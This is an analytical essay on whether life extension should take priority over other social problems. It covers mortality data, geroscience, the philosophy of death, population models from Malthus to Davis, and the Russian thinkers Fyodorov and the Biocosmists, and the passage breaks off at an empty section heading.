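# Should Ending Ageing and Death Come Before Other Social Problems? Life Extension and Social Reform

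## What it means to put the ending of death first

Life extension is the attempt to lengthen human life by slowing or reversing ageing, the biological decline that makes a person more likely each year to fall ill and die. Thinkers have argued since the 1790s about how it fits with social reform. Some philosophers, scientists and campaigners make the priority claim, that ageing and death are humanity's worst problem and society should tackle them ahead of poverty, injustice, war or climate change. Critics raise the diversion objection, that pursuing longer lives takes money, talent or attention from people with a stronger claim to them. Defenders give the precondition reply, that ending or delaying death would help to solve the other problems, or that nobody can solve them without it.

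The dispute becomes practical when every cause has to be funded from the same budget. Suppose a government or a rich donor has a billion dollars to give away. Laboratories want it to study why bodies decline and to test drugs that might slow the decline. Health ministries want it for bed nets against malaria, and other applicants would give cash to poor households or replace coal plants. Every choice has an opportunity cost, which is the good the same money would have done in its best other use.

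*Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause* estimates what it would cost to save lives by slowing ageing. It is written for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the cheapest ways to save lives. In its model, trials costing $60 million prove that metformin, a common diabetes drug, slows ageing. The drug adds three years to average life expectancy in a population of 10 billion, so 250 million more people survive until 2100, when medicine can extend life indefinitely. That works out to about 24 cents per life saved, some 10,000 times less than with bed nets. But this estimate counts only the cost of the trials, and it depends on metformin working and on the breakthrough arriving in 2100.

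### Four meanings of "first"

Putting the ending of death first may mean that death is the most serious evil, that the fight against it should get the largest share of the money, or that work on it should begin before other work. It may also be the causal claim that other problems depend on death and will persist until it ends. People shift between these meanings, though one can accept any of them and reject the rest.

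A doctor may believe that nothing worse than dying can happen to anyone, at any age, and still give every dollar to bed nets, because nets prevent deaths this year and no drug yet slows ageing. She may also see no reason to think that poverty or war would ease if people lived longer. Her budget would then be the same as that of someone who has never thought about ageing.

A health minister might judge a child's death from malaria far worse than a death at ninety, and buy bed nets before anything else, yet still spend more on ageing research. Nets are cheap, and once every household at risk has them, buying more achieves nothing, while ageing research can use billions for laboratories and long trials.

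A cause can also come first in time without being the most important or getting the most money. The head of a foundation who thinks extreme poverty is worse than ageing, and spends far more on fighting it, could still want a small trial of an ageing drug to start before anything else this year, because the trial needs years to produce a result and nobody can make up for a late start.

Finally, a climate campaigner might suspect that short lives contribute to climate change, because people who will not live to see the next century neglect it. The campaigner could still think a ruined climate is the greater evil and want the money spent on clean power now, since the world has to cut emissions long before anyone is likely to cure ageing.

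Campaigners do not always separate the size of a threat from how much should be spent on it. The *Zuzalu Declaration on Longevity Biotech (LongBio)* calls ageing and death the greatest threat facing humanity, above wars, authoritarianism and climate change, and asks for several programmes on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The size of the threat justifies that spending only if the money would work. *The Vitalist Declaration* calls death humanity's "core problem", which could mean the worst problem or the root of the others. The LEV Foundation's *Dublin Longevity Declaration* asks only for an urgent worldwide increase in resources against ageing-related disease, so a person could sign it and still want more spent on malaria than on ageing.

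Because of this ambiguity, the two sides can argue about different claims. A critic who shows that ageing research takes money from the poor has not refuted the claim that other problems depend on death, and a defender who shows that death is a terrible evil has not answered the critic's objection about money.

### Who dies, and of what

About 170,000 people die each day, though the figure varies slightly with the year and the method of counting. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025), part of the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, puts the total for 2023 at 60.1 million, or roughly 165,000 a day. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a regularly updated Our World in Data page, gives 63 million for 2025, about 173,000 a day. Children under five made up 4.67 million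 of the deaths in 2023, close to 13,000 a day.

The share of these deaths that comes from ageing is harder to settle. Campaigners usually say two thirds. *Fund a War On Aging* (M.F., 2013), a petition to the White House, gave that share, but it put deaths at 150,000 "every year", a figure that only makes sense per day. *Madrid against the clock*, the Live Forever Club's more recent report on a march in Spain, puts the toll from ageing at more than 110,000 a day, which is also about two thirds.

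The latest Global Burden of Disease data give a lower number because of how the diseases were classified. *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* (Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to sort 304 diseases and injuries by the ages at which they do most harm. Some peak in infancy, early adulthood or later adulthood. The rest, including heart disease, type 2 diabetes, chronic kidney disease and dementia, do more and more harm as people get older. Ashwin and colleagues call these ageing-related, and they make up just over two fifths of the world's disease burden.

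The figures of two fifths and two thirds can both be right, because campaigners count deaths while Ashwin and colleagues count disability-adjusted life years, which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they lose, in effect, to poor health. A death in infancy adds most of a lifetime to the total and a death at 88 adds a few years, so the diseases of old age make up a smaller share of the years lost than of deaths. Two thirds is believable as a share of deaths, since the GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators (2025), in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, attribute only 10.3 million of 60.0 million deaths to infections and to maternal, neonatal and nutritional causes together. But anyone who argues from 110,000 deaths a day has chosen to count every death equally, whatever the age, which is part of what the critics dispute.

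Neither number shows that ageing *causes* the deaths. Ashwin and colleagues define their group purely by the shape of a curve, and they warn that this definition does not imply that ageing is a single process or that medicine can alter it. Their algorithm put COVID-19 in the group only because the disease affects old people most severely. An earlier analysis of the 2017 data, *Measuring population ageing*, classed 92 of 293 causes of death and illness as age-related, and six of the 92 were injuries.

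Life expectancy also differs between rich and poor countries. Ashwin and colleagues report that life expectancy at birth in 2023 was 80.2 years in high-income countries and 64.5 in low-income ones, a gap of almost sixteen years. The gap between Monaco, at just over 86, and Nigeria, at 54.5, is about twice as wide. The average age at death differs even more. For women it is 80.9 in the high-income region and 38.0 in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Causes of Death Collaborators, though some of that difference arises because African populations are young and have few old people to die.

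Ashwin and colleagues calculate that eliminating every ageing-related disease would add 17.4 years to global life expectancy, while eliminating every disease of infancy would add 3.3. People in low-income countries would gain nearly as many years from catching up with high-income countries as the average person would gain from eliminating all ageing-related disease. Countries already know how to catch up, since the gap in life expectancy was about 26 years in 1973 and has narrowed without any treatment for ageing.

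Low-income countries hold only about 9 percent of the world's people, while ageing-related diseases occur everywhere. Even in the poorest group of countries, a child born today can expect to lose slightly more years of healthy life to ageing-related diseases than to diseases of infancy (9.05 against 9.03), because most children there now live long enough to grow old. Among the deaths occurring there now, diseases of infancy still account for more lost years.

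### What ageing research can do so far

The scientific case for working on ageing, rather than on cancer or heart disease one at a time, is called geroscience. *From wellness to medicine* (2026) traces its central hypothesis that ageing drives many chronic diseases at once, so a treatment that acted on ageing could delay all of them. The same reasoning extends to some infections. The philosopher Ingemar Patrick Linden points out in *Why we need to get serious about ending aging*, an essay for Upworthy Science, that about 93 percent of reported COVID-19 deaths in the United States were among people aged fifty or over.

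Animal experiments have supported the hypothesis. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five* (2025) lists the main results. Silencing one gene in the insulin-signalling pathway nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm. Researchers have also lengthened animals' lives by clearing out senescent cells, which have stopped working and send inflammatory signals to neighbouring cells, and by epigenetic reprogramming, which uses the technology behind cloning. The Zuzalu signatories say such work has slowed or reversed ageing by more than 30 percent in laboratory animals.

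Nobody has yet proved that any treatment slows ageing in people, partly because people live so long. A researcher can watch a laboratory worm's whole life in a few weeks, but a human trial that waited for its subjects to die of old age would take longer than the researcher's lifetime. Trials in people have therefore been comparatively short and have mostly tracked safety, symptoms and chemical markers. Blood measures such as glucose and cholesterol correlate closely with disease and death, according to the United Nations' *The Biology of Aging* (2025). But a drug may improve a marker without lengthening life, and only long trials that count illnesses and deaths can show whether people live longer.

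Public funding for the basic science is small. Linden says the division of ageing biology at the American National Institutes of Health received under 1 percent of the agency's $43 billion budget in 2021. Linden wants an effort at least as large as the response to COVID-19. The objection that this research diverts money from other social problems concerns modest sums at present, and becomes serious only if governments spend as much as Linden wants.

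Ending ageing would still fall well short of ending death. Linden reckons that people who never aged would be lucky to reach 2,000, because accidents would still kill them. An average lifespan of 2,000 years would mean a constant 1 in 2,000 risk of death each year, and half of every generation would be dead by about 1,400. Ashwin and colleagues get only 17.4 extra years because they remove the diseases that rise with age but leave others, such as gut and respiratory infections, which remain dangerous to old bodies. Linden instead imagines bodies that stay young. A Greek myth describes a third possibility, in which old people are kept alive but not well. Zeus made Tithonus immortal but let him go on ageing, until he babbled and the others could only shut him in a room.

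### Whether death is bad for the person who dies

The priority claim depends on death being bad for the person who dies, not only for the people left behind. The usual explanation is the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel defended in "Death" (1970). On this account, death harms people by taking away the good life they would otherwise have had. Someone who dies at thirty and would have had fifty more good years loses those years, while someone whose remaining life would have held nothing but agony may lose nothing.

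Bernard Williams, another philosopher, asked what gives a person a reason to want those further years. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, explains Williams's answer, which distinguishes two kinds of desire. Conditional desires are for things we want only if we are going to stay alive. A person may want a dental procedure in this way, but nobody stays alive in order to have one. Categorical desires, perhaps including the wish to see a child grow up, are themselves reasons to go on living, so death is bad for people who have them.

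The Greek philosopher Epicurus denied that death harms the person who dies. A harm needs somebody to suffer it, he argued, and a person and their death never exist at the same time. Defenders of the deprivation account reply that a loss need not be experienced. If a lawyer steals an inheritance and the heir never finds out, the heir is still worse off. An Epicurean will say that the heir at least exists when the money is lost. Defenders can answer by comparing whole lives. The person who lived is the one who loses, because their life contains less good than it could have. Philosophers still disagree about when the loss occurs.

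The puzzle matters less for a donor with one budget, because if Epicurus was right, a five-year-old who dies of malaria loses nothing either. An Epicurean donor could pay to relieve pain, hunger and grief, but could not count the child's death itself as a harm to the child. Critics who object that life extension diverts money from people who die young must therefore also assume, like their opponents, that death is bad for the person who dies.

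The two sides disagree mainly about death in old age. Lucretius, the Roman poet who followed Epicurus, compared the person who has lived well to a guest who has eaten enough and should leave the table, and added that the old must make room for the young. Daniel Callahan, a modern bioethicist, thought people can complete a full life by 65, and that death after 80 is sad but tolerable. Under the related idea of fair innings, society owes everyone a normal span of life, and people have a weaker claim on shared resources for years beyond it. Much of the public seems to agree. The writer David Ewing Duncan asked some 30,000 people at public talks how long they would like to live, and let them imagine breakthroughs in anti-ageing medicine. About 60 percent chose 80 years, and fewer than 1 percent chose forever.

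Linden, in *A Philosopher's Case Against Death*, reports these answers but thinks they are mistaken. Linden calls the acceptance of death after a full life the "Wise View" because nearly every major philosopher and religion has taught some form of it. Linden argues, in part, that people believe they can do nothing about death and so talk themselves out of wanting more life. Their stories encourage this attitude. Gilgamesh loses the plant of eternal life to a snake, and in *Harry Potter* the one who seeks immortality is the villain. This may well be true as psychology, but it doesn't show that the Wise View is false, since a comforting belief with a long tradition can still be correct.

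Linden's direct replies are stronger. Linden answers the claim that death in old age is natural by pointing out that cancer is natural too. Others claim that life needs a deadline to have any urgency, and Linden replies that an ageless person would still face plenty of deadlines, because some things can only happen at a certain time. The British bioethicist John Harris makes a related argument, summarised in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*. He argues that saving a life only ever delays a death, so a duty to save lives is also a duty to delay deaths, at any age. Supporters of fair innings would accept that these are the same duty but deny that it is equally strong at 20 and at 90.

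Public opinion is also less settled than Duncan's audiences suggest. In a survey described in the same article, Brian Earp and colleagues asked 198 British people to choose between possible worlds, and they preferred 2 million people living 100 years to 64 million living 75, by 69 percent to 31. The preference for longer lives began to weaken only at around 150 years. The sample is small, and the question was about future populations rather than the respondents' own lives, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that 80 years is plainly enough.

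The remaining argument for the Wise View is that a very long life would become boring. Williams argued that a person with a fixed character can enjoy only a finite range of experiences, and would use them up in a long enough life. Greene replies that people get bored because they remember the repetition. Memories fade, so a person could return to an old pleasure after several centuries and find it fresh. Williams assumed, without argument, that people who lived for ever would forget nothing. Greene's answer seems right as far as it goes, and the boredom argument has little force anyway against a life of 120 or 150 years.

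If Linden is right, a death at 85 is a real loss. The deprivation account measures that loss by the life that would otherwise have followed, so its size depends on the science. Ashwin and colleagues estimate that without ageing-related disease the years remaining to a person of 70 would more than double, which means that someone who died at 70 would lose more than twice as many years in a world with a cure. Today, most people who die at 85 lose a few years, while a child who dies of malaria loses most of a lifetime. A donor can therefore accept Linden's whole argument and still choose to pay for malaria nets.

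## 1793 to 1798: long life as a result of reform

The modern debate began in the 1790s with two writers who expected a just society to produce long lives. They therefore put reform first and saw no need to choose between the two goals.

In *Political Justice* (1793), the English philosopher William Godwin looked forward to a society of equals who would act on reason and need no government. In an appendix, he took up Benjamin Franklin's guess that "mind will one day become omnipotent over matter" and asked why the body should be an exception. He argued that thought already controls our voluntary movements and also affects the body involuntarily. In his examples, good news can relieve an illness, shock can kill, and a man who walks twenty miles with a purpose arrives fresher than one who sets out half-heartedly.

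Godwin thought reform could slow ageing because he blamed much of old age on the cares that "mistaken institutions" create. In his view, people worry, grow solemn, give up the habits of youth and stiffen. In a better society they would stay cheerful, mainly through benevolence, because pleasures lose their novelty but a person who works for the public good always has something to care about. Godwin also thought people might learn to control the circulation of the blood, because every movement we now control was once involuntary. He didn't promise immortality, called the whole appendix conjecture, and said his political argument didn't depend on it.

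Godwin also wrote in the appendix that in a long-lived society, the progress of truth would no longer have to start again every thirty years with each new generation. This remark is an early form of the precondition reply, since it treats longer life as a means of keeping social progress rather than a result of it.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and revolutionary, reached a similar hope by a more practical route. He wrote *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from an arrest warrant. He died in a prison cell in 1794, and the book appeared the next year. Its last chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, predicts that inequality will shrink between and within nations, and that human beings themselves will improve.

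Condorcet noticed that a working family's income lasts only as long as its head stays alive and healthy, so death keeps people poor. He proposed insurance, whereas a modern campaigner might conclude that society should fight death. Under his plan, families would pool their savings, and mathematicians would use the odds of dying at each age to work out pensions for the old, support for widows and orphans, and starting capital for young adults.

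The other major reform was schooling. Condorcet estimated that even in the most enlightened countries, scarcely one talented person in fifty got the education to use their talent. He thought educating everyone would multiply the number of scientists, who would improve farming and medicine and in time end contagious disease. Better food and housing would also help, as would ending both poverty and enormous wealth, two extremes he believed ruined health. The average length of life would then keep rising with "no assignable limit".

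Condorcet explained that an "indefinite" increase in life expectancy could mean two things. Life expectancy might rise for ever without passing a limit, for example from 80 to 90, then 95, then 97.5, but never past 100. Or it might eventually pass any given number. He said nobody yet knew which was true.

Both men also foresaw the population problem. Condorcet thought it was far in the future and trusted that by then people would not have more children than the world could feed, because they would feel a duty to make them happy. Godwin thought that people would lose interest in sex as their minds became more cultivated, and that they would stop having children once the earth was full.

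### What Malthus wanted to see

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, answered them both in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He accused Condorcet of mistaking a limit that nobody can locate for no limit at all. Breeders of Leicestershire sheep wanted small heads and legs, and each generation came closer. Nobody could say how small the heads would get, but they would never be as small as a rat's. Similarly, a gardener can't name the largest possible carnation but can be certain that it will not reach the size of a cabbage. This is a good argument against the idea that lifespans could increase without limit, though Condorcet had allowed that there might be one.

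Malthus argued against Godwin that excitement hides tiredness without removing it. If an eager walker sets out for another twenty miles, and then another twenty, the strength of his muscles will determine how far he goes. Malthus had a toothache as he wrote, and found that he forgot the pain for moments at a time while the tooth kept decaying. He added that women outlived men, although their education gave fewer of them reason to think strenuously.

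Malthus would have changed his mind if shown proof that the human race "has made, and is making, a decided progress" towards unlimited life, but he found no such trend in recorded history. Without one, he wrote, a person might as well predict that people will grow four eyes and four hands.

Condorcet was right that average life expectancy would rise. In France it was around thirty when he wrote, and it has since more than doubled, mostly because of cleaner water, better food and medicine, much as he had expected. Malthus has a stronger case on the natural duration of life, the age people reach when nothing cuts their lives short. In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* (2018), the two demographers reported no significant improvement in survival past 100 over the previous eighty years. Nobody has yet outlived Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. However, Malthus accepted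 predictions based on something already observed, and researchers have lengthened the lives of laboratory animals, which is at least an observation of that kind.

In his more famous argument, Malthus calculated that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while the food supply can at best grow by a fixed amount every 25 years. After 225 years there would be 512 times as many people but only ten times as much food. He concluded that hunger and disease must hold numbers down, and that a society on Godwin's plan would collapse within about thirty years, as scarcity brought back property and self-interest. He wrote that longer lives would leave the earth "more encumbered than ever" unless sexual desire faded faster than life lengthened.

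Godwin, in *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1801), replied that prudence and pride already kept people from marrying as freely as they might. Events since then have fitted this answer better than Malthus's figure of 512. The world has about eight times as many people as in 1798, most of them better fed, and wherever people have grown richer they have chosen to have fewer children.

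### Births and deaths in the long run

A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to hold steady. According to *Replacement Fertility* (2024), the rate was 0.72 in South Korea and 0.97 in Singapore in 2023, and 1.16 in Spain in 2022. In *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, the philosopher Max More cites United Nations figures from 2022, according to which two thirds of the world's people live in places with rates below 2.1.

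Birth rates determine whether a population grows without end, while lifespans mostly determine how large it is at a given moment. Suppose 100 young adults, half of them women, settle an island where a new generation arrives every 30 years. If each woman has 1.5 children, the next generations number 75, 56, 42 and 32. If nobody ever dies, the island will have 305 people after 120 years and will never reach 400.

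If each woman has three children and everyone dies at 60, only two generations are alive at once. Successive generations number 150, 225, 338 and 506, so after 120 years the island has 844 people, and its population keeps growing by half every 30 years. The islanders who die at 60 outnumber those who never die well before the 120 years are up.

Gavrilov and Gavrilova ran a much more careful version of this calculation for Sweden in *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (2010). They started from the 9 million Swedes of 2005, kept birth rates as they were and projected a century ahead. More summarises their scenarios:

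| What happens to ageing | Swedish population in 2105, compared with 2005 |
|---|---|
| No change | Down by about a third |
| 10 percent of people stop ageing | Down 28 percent |
| 10 percent stop ageing, and another 1 percent join them each year until only 5 percent refuse | Down 13.5 percent |
| Everyone stops ageing at 60 | Up 22 percent |
| Everyone's risk of death falls after 60 to that of a ten-year-old | Up 22 percent |
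| The same, starting at 40 | Up 47 percent |

If everyone stopped ageing at 60, half of all men would live past 134 and half of all women past 180, yet Sweden would end the century with only about 11 million people. Statistics Sweden's *The future population of Sweden 2025-2070* projects 10.7 million by 2030 without life extension, largely because of past immigration. Sweden is a favourable case, though. The Gavrilovs chose it for its detailed records and said in the interview that they had made no projection for the world.

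The philosopher John K. Davis and the demographer Shahin Davoudpour got a more alarming result. In ORBITER's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension*, Davis describes a population of a billion people who have 1.5 children per woman and live to 150 on average, and which triples in 125 years. The island's population also triples, but only because its founders arrive without parents or grandparents. A real population already contains several generations. If the island started with 178 old people, 133 adults and 100 children, and nobody ever died, its population could grow by at most 73 percent. Davis also writes that the tripled population would then stay at 3 billion indefinitely, which can't be right, because the total would fall once people began to die at 150 and smaller generations replaced larger ones.

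The better reason to worry is that the maximum population rises steeply as birth rates approach two children per woman. At 1.5 children per woman, the island where nobody dies can hold at most 4 times the number of founders, but at 1.9 it can hold 20 times. Davis (2023) finds in *Life Extension and Overpopulation* that a life expectancy of 120 would add little to the population at the birth rates of rich countries, but that halting ageing, which would give an average life of about 1,000 years, could cause severe overpopulation even at very low birth rates.

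Population growth would then depend largely on whether people who live for centuries would still have so few children. Today's low birth rates describe women whose fertile years end in middle age. If a treatment kept women fertile, a woman who had one child every century would have ten in a thousand years. *Opportunities and challenges of a world with negligible senescence* (Hughes, Kuhn and colleagues, 2015) models a world in which medicine nearly abolishes disease and infertility from the 2020s. Its central projection for 2100 is 14.8 billion people, against 10.1 billion without the treatment. Different assumptions about births give between 11.6 and 20 billion, a range wider than the 4.7 billion people the treatment adds in the central projection.

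Over a few decades, however, lowering death rates can slow population decline more than raising birth rates, because births add people gradually and the old people who would live longer are already alive. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* (2025) compares the two effects by 2050. On current trends, Bulgaria's population would fall from 6.9 million to 5.5 million. It would fall to 5.9 million if the birth rate jumped at once to replacement level, and to 6.3 million if death rates fell to Japan's. At least 28 countries show the same pattern. In these countries, longer life would partly offset population decline, at least until mid-century.

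### Davis's life-years argument

Davis (2005) argues in *Life-extension and the Malthusian objection* that society should not forbid life extension even if it brings crowding and shortages. A ban would deprive those who want the treatment of years of life, while allowing it would make those who refuse it live through crowded years. Losing a year of life is worse than living through a crowded one, and the people who want longer lives have more years at stake, even if they are a minority.

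If 200 of 1,000 people would accept the treatment and live to 1,000 instead of 80, a ban would deprive them of 184,000 years of life. The 800 who refuse would live 64,000 years between them, so even if all those years were crowded, the ban would do more harm than the crowding. If the treatment only extends life to 150, the ban takes away 14,000 years, and the argument against it works only if losing a year is nearly five times as bad as living a crowded one. So the argument works only if the treatment makes lives very long or a large share of people want it.

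Davis's argument also depends on the crowding being bearable. If shortages turn into famine, the people who refused treatment lose years of life too, and often more of them at younger ages. A supporter of fair innings would object to adding up the years, because one person's nine-hundredth year has a weaker claim than another's thirtieth. Davis gives a reason not to ban life extension, but that is not enough to justify paying for it before anything else.

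Davis would rather prevent the crowding with a policy he calls Forced Choice, which would let people have longer lives or as many children as they liked, but not both. If lives averaged 150 years and only half of women had a child, the population would grow by a third and then decline. Davis defends the limit with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets the state restrict people's freedom to stop them harming others. He adds that people who take the treatment have accepted its terms, and that nobody has a right to both an unnaturally long life and unlimited children.

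The obvious difficulty is enforcement, because a government would have to know who had taken the treatment and stop them having children, perhaps for centuries. Davis considers and rejects the objection that societies will fail at this and that radical life extension is therefore probably wrong. China's one-child policy is the nearest precedent, but it is weak evidence either way because, as More points out, Chinese fertility had already fallen from six births per woman to below three before the policy began.

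### Consumption

Even with few births, people who stay alive go on eating, travelling and heating their homes. In the projection by Hughes and colleagues, the world of 2100 has almost 50 percent more people and each produces 30 percent more, so the economy is about 90 percent larger. Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence* (2015) quotes the projected effects. Carbon dioxide passes 600 parts per million, compared with roughly 430 today, and could reach 800 if the world burned more coal. Without new ways to produce food, reducing the share of people who go hungry might become almost impossible.

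Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for longevity research, replies that the same model run in the 1930s would have left out the green revolution, which multiplied harvests. Aubrey de Grey (2015), a biologist and campaigner against ageing, argues that technology keeps raising the number of people the earth can support. He concedes that the increases come in spurts, and that the question is whether technology can keep up.

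For the climate, this depends mainly on how clean each person's energy is. If the world stops burning fossil fuels, a few billion extra people will add little carbon. If it doesn't, ten billion people with ordinary lifespans will do severe damage anyway. Timing also matters, because emissions have to fall within decades and, judging by the Swedish figures, longer lives would take most of a century to change the size of a population. The objection is stronger for farmland and wild species, where clean energy helps less, but nobody has good estimates of those effects. *The Geroscience Perspective on One Health* (2025) calls the environmental effect of anti-ageing drugs hard to estimate, since nobody knows how far they would lengthen life.

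Critics who oppose life extension because it increases consumption must also explain why the same objection doesn't apply to bed nets. A child saved from malaria by a net will consume for sixty years or more and may have children, which adds far more consumption than a few extra years at 85. One answer is that parents tend to have fewer children once they expect them to survive, so saving children eventually slows population growth. It is unknown whether adding years to old age would have any such effect.

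## 1870s to 1920s: death as the cause of social injustice

Godwin and Condorcet expected a just society to produce long lives. From the 1870s, the Russian librarian Nikolai Fyodorov argued the reverse, that people could not live justly together until they had defeated death. After the 1917 revolution, an anarchist group called the Biocosmists made a similar claim in the language of class struggle, blaming death for private property and for hostility between classes and nations. If they were right, the diversion objection would be much weaker, because money spent on defeating death would also remove the cause of injustice.

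### Fyodorov's common task

Fyodorov (1829–1903; also spelled Fedorov) worked for 25 years at the Rumyantsev Museum in Moscow, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*. He was a prince's illegitimate son who lived mostly on tea and hard rolls and gave away his belongings whenever he moved. He published nothing, but after his death two followers turned his notes into a book, *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, which the publisher gave away.

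Fyodorov's "common task" was to abolish death and bring back to life everyone who had ever died. He meant that the dead would return in real bodies. Sarah Young recounts in a lecture on Fyodorov that Dostoevsky wrote to one of Fyodorov's followers to ask whether this was what he meant.

*Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) traces Fyodorov's reasoning to the droughts and famines of the late nineteenth century, which colonial rule and capitalism made far deadlier. Fyodorov saw two failures of kinship in these disasters. People treated one another as strangers, and nature blindly starved and killed them. He thought people could not repair one without repairing the other, because those who compete for markets and territory are only continuing nature's struggle for survival and make themselves "tools of the blind force of nature".

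Fyodorov thought that generations compete too. Children push their parents aside, live on what the parents built and then look down on them as backward. He called this pattern, which modern people call progress, "generational egoism".

He concluded from this that the living have a duty to the dead. He argued that colleagues and fellow citizens can be replaced, but neither another person nor a memory can replace a parent, so people who truly loved their dead parents would try to bring them back to life.

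Fyodorov, an Orthodox Christian, thought people should use science to raise the dead rather than wait for God to do it. He believed Christ had shown them what to do but not how. In his plan, historians would study the ancestors, biologists would study the body, and physicists would learn to control the weather. Armies would stop fighting each other and fire their explosives into the sky to make rain, as American experimenters had tried to do in 1891. Expeditions would search the moon and planets for the scattered particles of ancestors' bodies, and the resurrected would eventually settle there. People would no longer die or have children.

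He wanted every settlement to have its cemetery at the centre, with the school and museum beside the graves. He also wanted educated people to stop separating knowledge from action. He thought the gulf between the learned and the unlearned was worse than the gulf between rich and poor, since only the learned knew enough to fight death, and they were using their knowledge for industry and war.

People have a duty to raise the dead only if they can do it. A person's memories and character depend on the fine structure of the brain, which decays soon after death. Collecting the atoms would not restore that structure, just as collecting the ash would not restore a burned letter. Even if resurrection were possible, people would have to weigh this duty against what they owe to those who are hungry now. Fyodorov could answer that the same science would serve both, because learning to control rain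 would also prevent famine. But preventing famine is an equally good reason to study rain whether or not anyone hopes to raise the dead.

### Poverty in a world without death

In a late essay, "Supramoralism", Fyodorov contrasted the question of life and death with the socialists' question of wealth and poverty. He called ordinary poverty "artificial", because people cause it, and mortality a "natural" poverty that everyone shares. Chepurin and Dubilet quote his conclusion: "As long as there is death, there is likewise poverty". He added that once people had won immortal life "through great effort", poverty would be impossible.

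Fyodorov's claim that poverty will last as long as death does is true by definition if being mortal counts as a kind of poverty, but then it doesn't explain why some people have enough food and others don't. If he meant ordinary poverty, he had to explain how immortality would end it. People who never died might still go hungry, and landlords could go on collecting rent indefinitely.

His explanation seems to lie in the "great effort". On his account, people can defeat death only by mastering nature and working together as one family, and people who had done both would already have ended poverty. In that case, abundance and cooperation would end poverty, rather than immortality, and both would have to come before immortality, which is roughly the order Condorcet expected.

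Fyodorov came close to admitting that his position was circular. He called the division into rich and poor "the source of all evil" and thought it kept people from taking up the common task of defeating death. On his view, then, people could not abolish classes until they had defeated death, but classes stopped them from defeating it. He gave no clear account of how anyone could break the circle.

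He still wanted nothing to do with the socialists. He complained that they put their faith in cities and factories and excused capitalism as a necessary stage of history. In his view, revolution merely replaced people's duty to their ancestors with duties among the living. He did agree with Marx, without naming him, that industry had created the proletariat by driving peasants off the land. But he thought the peasants had lost their parents' graves as well as their livelihood.

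### The Biocosmists' argument

Alexander Agienko (1889–1937), a priest's son who wrote as Svyatogor, was an anarchist poet and a commander of the Black Guards, an anarchist militia, in 1917. In December 1920 he and another poet, Alexander Yaroslavsky, founded the Biocosmists. Their slogan was "Immortalism and Interplanetarism", meaning the conquest of death and of space. Svyatogor condensed their beliefs into twelve clauses, which date from the early 1920s and appeared in English as *Our Affirmations* (2015). He developed the argument in the group's magazine, *Biocosmist*, in *The Doctrine of the Fathers and Anarchism-Biocosmism* (1922). Together they give an argument with four premises:

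1. People know that they will die, and fear for their lives makes them timid, base and dishonest.
2. The same limit on their time is at the root of private property and sets individuals, classes and nations against one another.
3. Science has begun to make it possible to defeat death.
4. Nobody can defeat death alone, so the attempt would unite people in a common effort.

Svyatogor concluded that the struggle for immortality is the true basis of a just society and should be the revolution's highest aim.

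He asserted the link between death and property without explaining it. Perhaps he thought that people who expect to die pile up possessions for security, or to leave to their children. But a person who might live for a thousand years could face many more failed harvests and lost jobs, and so has more reason to save. The link between fear and hostility is more plausible, and in the 1980s psychologists turned it into a theory they could test by experiment.

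His confidence in science came partly from the work of Eugen Steinach, a Viennese physiologist who tried to rejuvenate animals and people by operating on their sex glands, and Nikolai Kravkov, a Petrograd pharmacologist who tried to revive dead tissue. Doctors later gave up Steinach's operation.

The claim about unity doesn't depend on the others, since people can rally round a shared goal even if it is unrelated to the cause of their quarrels. The American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson makes a similar appeal today. But people have to want the goal. Svyatogor expected everyone to come to share Biocosmist ideas, after which society would need no force, and he wrote that "another option is impossible". Almost no one in David Ewing Duncan's audiences chose to live for ever, which suggests that Svyatogor was probably wrong to expect everyone to agree.

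Svyatogor also argued that because people are confined to one place, as well as to one lifetime, they become attached to a home town, a state or a race. He called this the secondary root of evil, after death. He considered even internationalism narrow because it was limited to Earth.

### Immortality as the revolution's maximum programme

In 1922 the Bolsheviks were still consolidating power after a civil war, and Svyatogor had to explain why revolutionaries should concern themselves with immortality. He proposed that the revolution first destroy class divisions. As the old order gave way, the Soviet state would turn its strength against nature. Until then it would have to be a dictatorship. Svyatogor accepted the coercion this involved and dismissed complaints about the loss of individual freedom as "nonsensical".

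But he wanted the Biocosmists to adopt at once what he called the "maximum program" of immortality and space travel, because he thought this would give the fighters unity and fervour. He took the term from an earlier revolutionary party.

In both texts Svyatogor called the end of class division a "necessary prerequisite" for taking up the Biocosmists' questions properly. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that death is the root of class division. If workers can abolish classes while everyone is still mortal, they don't need to defeat death to do it. He could have replied that a classless society of mortals would not last, because fear and greed would create new classes. Immortality would then protect a just society built by other means, much as Godwin thought long lives would save each generation from having to learn the truth again.

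The Soviet authorities closed *Immortality*, the journal of the group's Petrograd branch, on charges of pornography. Svyatogor later wrote antireligious articles for the League of Godless Militants. Police arrested him in June 1937, and that November he was sentenced to eight years in a labour camp. Nobody knows what happened to him afterwards.

### The doctrine of the fathers

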